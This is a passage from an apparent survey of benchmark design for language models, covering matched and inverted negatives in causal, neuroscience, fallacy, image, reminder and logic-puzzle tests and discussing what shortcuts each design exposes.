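Inversion also causes a problem for the 22.6% of questions in the ordinary set that ask which action does *not* fit the conditions. An action that was unrelated to the readings before the inversion is still unrelated afterwards. If the inverted set kept these questions, the old answer would still be right and the answer key would be wrong.

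Word matching is probably not the main reason for the old answers. When De Silva and colleagues used placeholders to replace words that appeared in the conditions and in only one of the options, the four leading models lost only 2.1 points on average. The models seem to rely on learned associations between equipment and faults, without checking whether the readings are abnormal. Asking whether anything needs attention, without listing actions, would test this more directly.

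### Reversing the answer by changing the question

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of similar questions to test what a model learns from training. Both questions in a pair involve the same three events, but the answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The model trains on one question and is tested on the other. If it has learned only to associate those events with an answer, it will get the test question wrong every time.

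The questions come in three sets, named after the causal structure of their *base* items. In a confounder, one event causes two others. In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In a collider, two events each cause a third. Each set also has as many *opposite* items as base items. In an opposite item, one event directly causes another and the third is irrelevant. The table shows both structures for the confounder set.

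| Structure | Events | Does the first event cause the second, during the third? | Does the third event cause the first two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Umbrella sales, traffic jams, monsoon season | No | Yes |
| Opposite | Typing practice, typing speed, city budget week | Yes | No |

Without the opposite items, the answer would always be "no" for the first type of question and "yes" for the second, so a model could answer from the form of the question alone. Wang and colleagues also phrased half of the pairs as statements to judge instead of questions.

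In these pairs, the answer changes because the second question is about a different relation. The monsoon increases umbrella sales in both questions, so no effect changes sign and the pairs are not inverted controls. A model has to identify which event causes which, but it doesn't have to combine the signs of effects along a chain.

Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained in four ways. In the noisy-prefix test, they also inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. The figures are percentages of the 1,000 questions in each test set, and guessing would give 50%.

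| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Written reasoning, noisy prefix | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning gradually removed | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning gradually removed, noisy prefix | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

A model trained on answers alone scored 52.4%, about the same as with no training, which suggests that it learned very little from the answers. Wang and colleagues take this result as evidence that such training makes a model rely on the similarity between questions, but a model that did so should score far below 50%.

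Training with written reasoning worked much better. The reasoning states the causal structure before giving the answer, for example that no causal path leads from the first event to the second. At test time the model sees only the question and isn't given the structure. The improvement is real, but a model could get the same answers without knowing the direction of any cause. Every opposite item contains an irrelevant event, such as city budget week, and no base item does, so a model could learn to spot the irrelevant event and then answer according to the type of question. WIQA's questions about unrelated changes have the same weakness. A harder version of the test would use three related events in both structures.

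The noisy prefix reduced accuracy by 16.1 points on average after training with written reasoning, and by 9.2 points after training that gradually removed the reasoning. The second method first trains the model on the full reasoning, then stops rewarding it for reproducing the earliest words, then progressively later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that this method makes the model depend less on wording and more on causal structure.

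The design allows a more ordinary explanation. The irrelevant passage comes at the start of the reasoning, so its words are the first that the second method drops from training, while the other model keeps learning to reproduce them throughout. A fairer test would put the passage at the end of the reasoning, or add it only after training had finished.

### Choosing between two abstracts

BrainBench is the oldest of these tests, and the models it compared are long out of date. To build it, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and had neuroscientists write a second version of each, with the same background and methods but different results. An altered abstract might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases",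 and Luo and colleagues made further edits where needed to keep the text consistent. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair. A bias towards answering "yes" can't affect the score, because each choice is between a real abstract and an altered one.

The models never received this as a question. Luo and colleagues instead measured the *perplexity* of each version, which is how surprising a model finds the text:

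perplexity = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text) ]

Here t is the number of words or word pieces, and p is the probability the model gave each one based on the text before it. If a two-word text has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 altered abstracts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a later study using these abstracts, reports a smaller but still clear gap between people and models on them.

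Luo and colleagues checked whether the models were using a surface strategy, such as picking whichever version sounds more like a typical neuroscience paper. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so odd wording in the altered sentences can't account for most of their success. They also did worse when sentences from other papers in the same subfield replaced some of the abstract, so they must have been using information about the particular study. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

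These checks don't show what that information was. Researchers write the opening of an abstract after they know how the study came out, so it often hints at the result. A model could detect an altered result because it fits the opening less well, without predicting anything from the methods. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid changes that could be detected from the rest of the abstract. Removing the background and testing models on only the methods and results would be one way to measure how much these hints help.

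Later work suggests that fairly simple models can find enough patterns in the literature to do well. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The same models did just as well when trained on the same papers with every letter in reverse order. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison after correcting errors in the original experiment and also found no significant difference between forward and reversed text.

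The small models are stronger evidence than the reversed text. Models that small can't do much step-by-step reasoning, and the scoring method doesn't let them write any out. Reversing the letters preserves all the information about which methods go with which results. It shows that the models don't need to read in the human order, but not whether the patterns they learned are shallow or deep. A model might have learned only that certain words tend to appear together, or it might have learned real regularities in how the brain responds to certain treatments. Either could produce a lower perplexity for the true result.

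BrainBench rewards models for relying on prior beliefs, which are a likely source of error on inverted controls. The real result is presumably the more typical one in most pairs, so a model that expects typical results will usually be right. That is acceptable in a test of forecasting, which is what Luo and colleagues wanted. To test whether a model follows a mechanism, they could state in the methods that one effect is reversed in the study's animals, then check whether the model prefers the altered abstract.

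## How do tests outside causal reasoning build similar negatives?

A model can learn what a right answer usually looks like. Researchers who study arguments, images, conversations and logic puzzles guard against this much as the designers of drug tests do. The most detailed solution, from a study of fallacies published in September 2026, adds a second control that the drug test lacks.

### Valid arguments that resemble fallacies

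A fallacy detector labels an argument with the fallacy it commits, or with "none". Many everyday arguments follow a common pattern, called an *argumentation scheme*. Each scheme has *critical questions* that must have satisfactory answers for the argument to be good. For an appeal to expert opinion, these include whether the person cited is a real expert and whether the claim is within their field. An argument about the climate that cites a climatologist passes, but if it cites a talk-show host instead, it commits the fallacy called appeal to authority.

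Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that existing tests almost never include valid arguments that share a fallacy's scheme, such as a legitimate appeal to an expert. The valid items are mostly what was left after the fallacies were labelled, so a detector can score well by treating every appeal to an expert as a fallacy. Two annotators examined 183 valid items from four benchmarks and found only 3 that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies without committing it. They often disagreed about which items qualified, so the exact count is uncertain, but it is clearly small.

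Singh and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments, which they released as Scheme Foils. As a matched negative for each fallacious comment, the model wrote a valid argument for the same conclusion, using the same scheme and a similar length and tone. Most of the fallacious comments came from CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 comments on news articles that crowd workers wrote with help from a language model (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024, *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies*).

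A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own valid comments and 58.9% of the matched negatives. For a classifier trained and tested on Reddit comments, the figures were 5.7% and 62.0%.

### The wrong-scheme control

The new arguments may just have been harder to judge. To check, Singh and colleagues had Gemini write another valid argument on each topic using a different scheme, such as generalizing from a large set of measurements instead of citing a climatologist. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the classifier should label both kinds of argument as appeals to authority about equally often.

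On average, the model gave the original fallacy's label to matched negatives 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. It gave wrong-scheme arguments that label only 0.4% of the time, and 85.9% of the time it gave them the label of the fallacy that goes with their own scheme.

This is good evidence that the scheme determines which fallacy the classifier names, but weaker evidence that the scheme is why it flags the argument. A detector might flag both kinds of argument only because they are machine-written. If it then had to name a fallacy and chose the one closest to each argument's scheme, the gap would look much the same.

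The classifier flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments, an even higher rate than for the matched negatives. Annotators confirmed only 77.5% of a sample of 40 as valid, so some of these flags may be correct, but probably no more than a quarter. The instructions to Gemini also differed. For the wrong-scheme arguments, they included a check that a reader would recognize the scheme, which may have made those schemes more obvious.

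It would help to have a third set of arguments that are valid and also written by Gemini, but whose schemes don't correspond to any of the eight fallacies. If the classifier didn't flag those, a tendency to flag machine-written text couldn't explain the other flags. The closest existing evidence comes from text already in the benchmarks, where the classifier flagged 7 of 13 valid arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy, but only 21 of 110 that did not. That supports Singh and colleagues, although 13 arguments is a very small sample.

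They conclude that the classifier can recognize a scheme but can't tell good uses of it from bad ones. This seems too strong, because the classifier's published accuracies imply that it labeled about 80% of CoCoLoFa's real fallacies correctly (assuming "none" is the most common label), compared with about 41% of the matched negatives. Something other than the scheme must affect its answers, though it could be the difference between Gemini's writing and the crowd workers'.

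### Language models as fallacy detectors

Singh and colleagues also tested three language models without training them on the benchmark. The models had to choose a fallacy from a list or answer "none", without reasoning first. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which gives the gap in percentage points.

| Detector | Ordinary valid comments flagged | Matched negatives flagged | Gap in use of the original fallacy's label |
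|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6 | 58.9 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 | 25.5 |

All three models named the original fallacy far more often for matched negatives than for wrong-scheme arguments. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 also flagged matched negatives more often than ordinary comments, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged almost the same share of each. But when the prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, all three flagged matched negatives less often than ordinary comments, by 7.7 points for Sonnet 5, 33.2 for Haiku 4.5 and 25.6 for Qwen3.6-27B.

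A sensible reader might do the same, since an argument written to be sound is probably better than a typical comment on a news site. The list of fallacy names seems to have caused much of the over-flagging, perhaps because "appeal to authority" seems to fit anything that cites an authority. Nobody has tested whether these models would do better if they could reason before answering.

The matched negatives are mostly sound. Three student volunteers judged 72 of them and confirmed 67 as valid by majority vote. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments based on CoCoLoFa, so faulty negatives can't explain its high false-alarm rate. The volunteers were less convinced by some types, confirming only 7 of 9 appeals to expert opinion and 6 of 9 generalizations.

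### Choosing negatives instead of writing them

Test authors can also find negatives in existing text. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition, selected valid Reddit arguments because each resembled a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa classifier on 473 of these arguments. It flagged 26.2% as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary valid Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched negatives Gemini wrote for Reddit. The selected arguments were therefore harder for the classifier than ordinary comments, but easier than Gemini's negatives.

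One result fits poorly with the claim that detectors follow schemes. When the classifier flagged a Touché argument, its label matched the fallacy that the argument resembled only 15.1% of the time. With eight types in roughly equal numbers, labels unrelated to the resemblance would match about 12.5% of the time. Perhaps the organisers judged resemblance too loosely for the schemes to match, or perhaps Gemini's arguments display their schemes more plainly than real ones do.

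### Should authors edit or write afresh?

Singh and colleagues decided against editing each fallacy, for instance by replacing the talk-show host with a climatologist, because an edited argument keeps most of the fallacy's wording. A detector might then flag it for the leftover words, and nobody could tell whether the words or the scheme caused the flag. A small edit also can't produce a wrong-scheme argument, which needs new reasoning.

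Other critics of small edits mainly use them as training data. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, call the changes simplistic. When they trained models to judge whether a text is favourable, looser rewrites worked better than hand-made edits in some settings. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that training on edits can do harm if the edits change only one of several features that matter. A test has a similar weakness if its inverted controls always reverse the first link, because it never checks whether a model uses the other links.

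Fresh writing lacks the main advantage of an edit, though. If two texts differ in one word and a model reliably answers them differently, that word must be the reason. When the texts are written separately, the reason could be an example, the tone or the writer's habits. Edits therefore make a model's successes easier to interpret, while fresh writing does the same for its false alarms. Even a small edit needs checking, since Gardner and colleagues warn that people who edit items can introduce new artifacts.

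For drug mechanisms, editing seems the better starting point, because reversing a link takes only a word or two. Frias's method of varying wording and meaning separately can then show whether the wording left unchanged affects the answers.

### Changing the picture and keeping the question

In a test with images, changing the image can change the correct answer while the question stays the same. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 687 pairs of images. One edit changes the weight printed on an object from 8 kg to 4 kg. Others change the number of objects, their positions, or a rule such as the angle of a mirror in a laser diagram. A program drew three quarters of the pairs, and the rest are edited pictures from a set of mathematics problems. A model that answers from the question alone will give the same answer for both images, so it can't get both right.

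Zhu and colleagues report how often a model gets both images right, which is the same measure as contrast consistency. They also report a *collapse rate*, which is the share of pairs with the same answer to both images, out of all pairs in which the model gets at least one image right. That total includes pairs the model gets fully right, so the collapse rate tends to fall as accuracy rises. The last column of the table excludes those pairs and is calculated from the published figures. All figures are percentages.

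| Model | Both images right | Collapse rate | Same answer to both, when only one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 | 76 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best pair accuracy of the 24 models tested. It rarely collapses because it rarely gets an image wrong, but when it misses one of a pair, it repeats the answer it gave for the other image about half the time. When Kimi K2.6 fails, it usually gives a new wrong answer or no usable answer. Responses that run out of space count as neither correct nor collapsed, which may make Kimi look more responsive to the edits than it is.

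A model that repeats its answer may have missed a small change in the picture rather than ignored the picture altogether, much as a model can miss one reversed word in a prompt. In some of the program-drawn tasks, collapse became less common as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant details, so at least part of the problem is perception.

The test also includes edits of similar size to irrelevant parts of the image. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of relevant edits and 2% of irrelevant ones, which is close to ideal. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 40%, so many of its apparent updates may just be instability.

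Showing both images in one conversation can make a model more likely to repeat its answer. Qwen3.6-Plus had a collapse rate of 6.8% when it saw the images separately, but repeated its first answer in 39.2% of cases when the edited image followed the original. The two rates use slightly different totals. GPT-4o's rate fell from 50.6% to 13.2%. It is probably better to test the two versions of an inverted pair in separate conversations.

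These scores don't measure general accuracy on pictures, because Zhu and colleagues removed pairs that were too easy and told the models not to write out their reasoning.

### Removing the need to act

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can remind someone of something at the right moment without being asked. A user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model should then mention the cello. In the negative version, the user adds before arriving that the driver has just reminded them about it. The conversation still mentions the cello and the arrival, but the model no longer has a reason to bring the cello up.

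The test has 289 negatives. In 156 of them, an added event removes the risk, as in the taxi example. The other 133 concern personal rules, such as a spending limit, and change the facts so that the user doesn't break the rule.

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the needed reminder in 98.2% of the standard positive samples but handled only 43.9% of the negatives correctly. GPT-4o scored 62.9% on the positives and 82.7% on the negatives. H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. By that measure, the two are about equally good at telling when a reminder is needed, and GPT-5.2 scores higher on the positives because it gives reminders much more readily. The comparison is rough because the positives include two kinds of task that have no negatives.

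Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning may tend to remind in every case. Moving GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to high effort raised its score on positives from 89.8% to 98.2% but left its score on negatives almost unchanged, at 42.9% and 43.9%, so these results don't show that reasoning causes the tendency.

An unnecessary reminder is also a mild error, and the owner of a valuable cello might welcome one. The design may even encourage such reminders, because the added event mentions the cello a second time and the positive version does not. In a fairer positive version, the driver would compliment the cello without reminding anyone to take it.

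### When the average hides the changes

A computer can check the answer to a logic puzzle after every edit. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translated puzzles into formal statements and changed one relation at a time, for example from "to the right of" to "to the left of". A solver determined whether the correct answer had changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the edited statements back into English. Human reviewers accepted 89 of 90 sampled translations.

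Many edits left the correct answer the same, and average accuracy then hardly moved. On the FOLIO logic problems, Gemma 3-27B got 95 of 117 questions right before any edits and 96 after one edit. But 11 of the 68 edited questions changed result, six from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Including the 49 unedited questions also made the average look more stable.

Some of these switches could be ordinary instability rather than a sign that the model lost track of the logic. Thatikonda and colleagues test the switches against the assumption that correctness should never change, but don't compare them with the switches that a harmless rewording would cause.

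Edits that change the correct answer are closer to inverted controls. On 50 FOLIO questions, such edits lowered Gemma 3-27B's accuracy by 23.3 points, whereas single edits that kept the answer raised it by 3.6. Gemma gave the old answer 27.5% of the time. It may have memorized the questions, since FOLIO is a public benchmark, but the edited problems may also be harder, and with so few possible answers, some errors will match the old answer by chance.

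The much smaller Qwen3-4B lost a similar 22.7 points on FOLIO. On object-ordering puzzles, though, it lost only 0.3 points when the answer changed and gave the old answer 3.4% of the time, so even a small model can follow a reversed relation when the puzzle is easy enough.

The table compares these designs with the inverted control.

| Test item | What stays the same | What changes | Shortcut it can expose |
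|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted control | Names, chain and most wording | Direction of one effect | Accepting any complete chain |
| Matched negative in Scheme Foils | Topic, conclusion and scheme | Wording, and whether the argument is sound | Treating a scheme as a fallacy |
| Wrong-scheme argument in Scheme Foils | Topic, length and tone | Scheme and wording | Choosing the label from the topic |
| VisualFLIP pair | Question and most of the image | The detail that decides the answer | Answering from the question alone |
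| TriggerBench negative | Usually the earlier remark and the trigger | Whether anyone still needs to act | Always giving a reminder |
| Symbolic edit with a new answer | Most of the puzzle | One logical relation | Repeating the original answer |
| Symbolic edit with the same answer | Most of the puzzle and its answer | One or more logical relations | Changing the answer after any edit |
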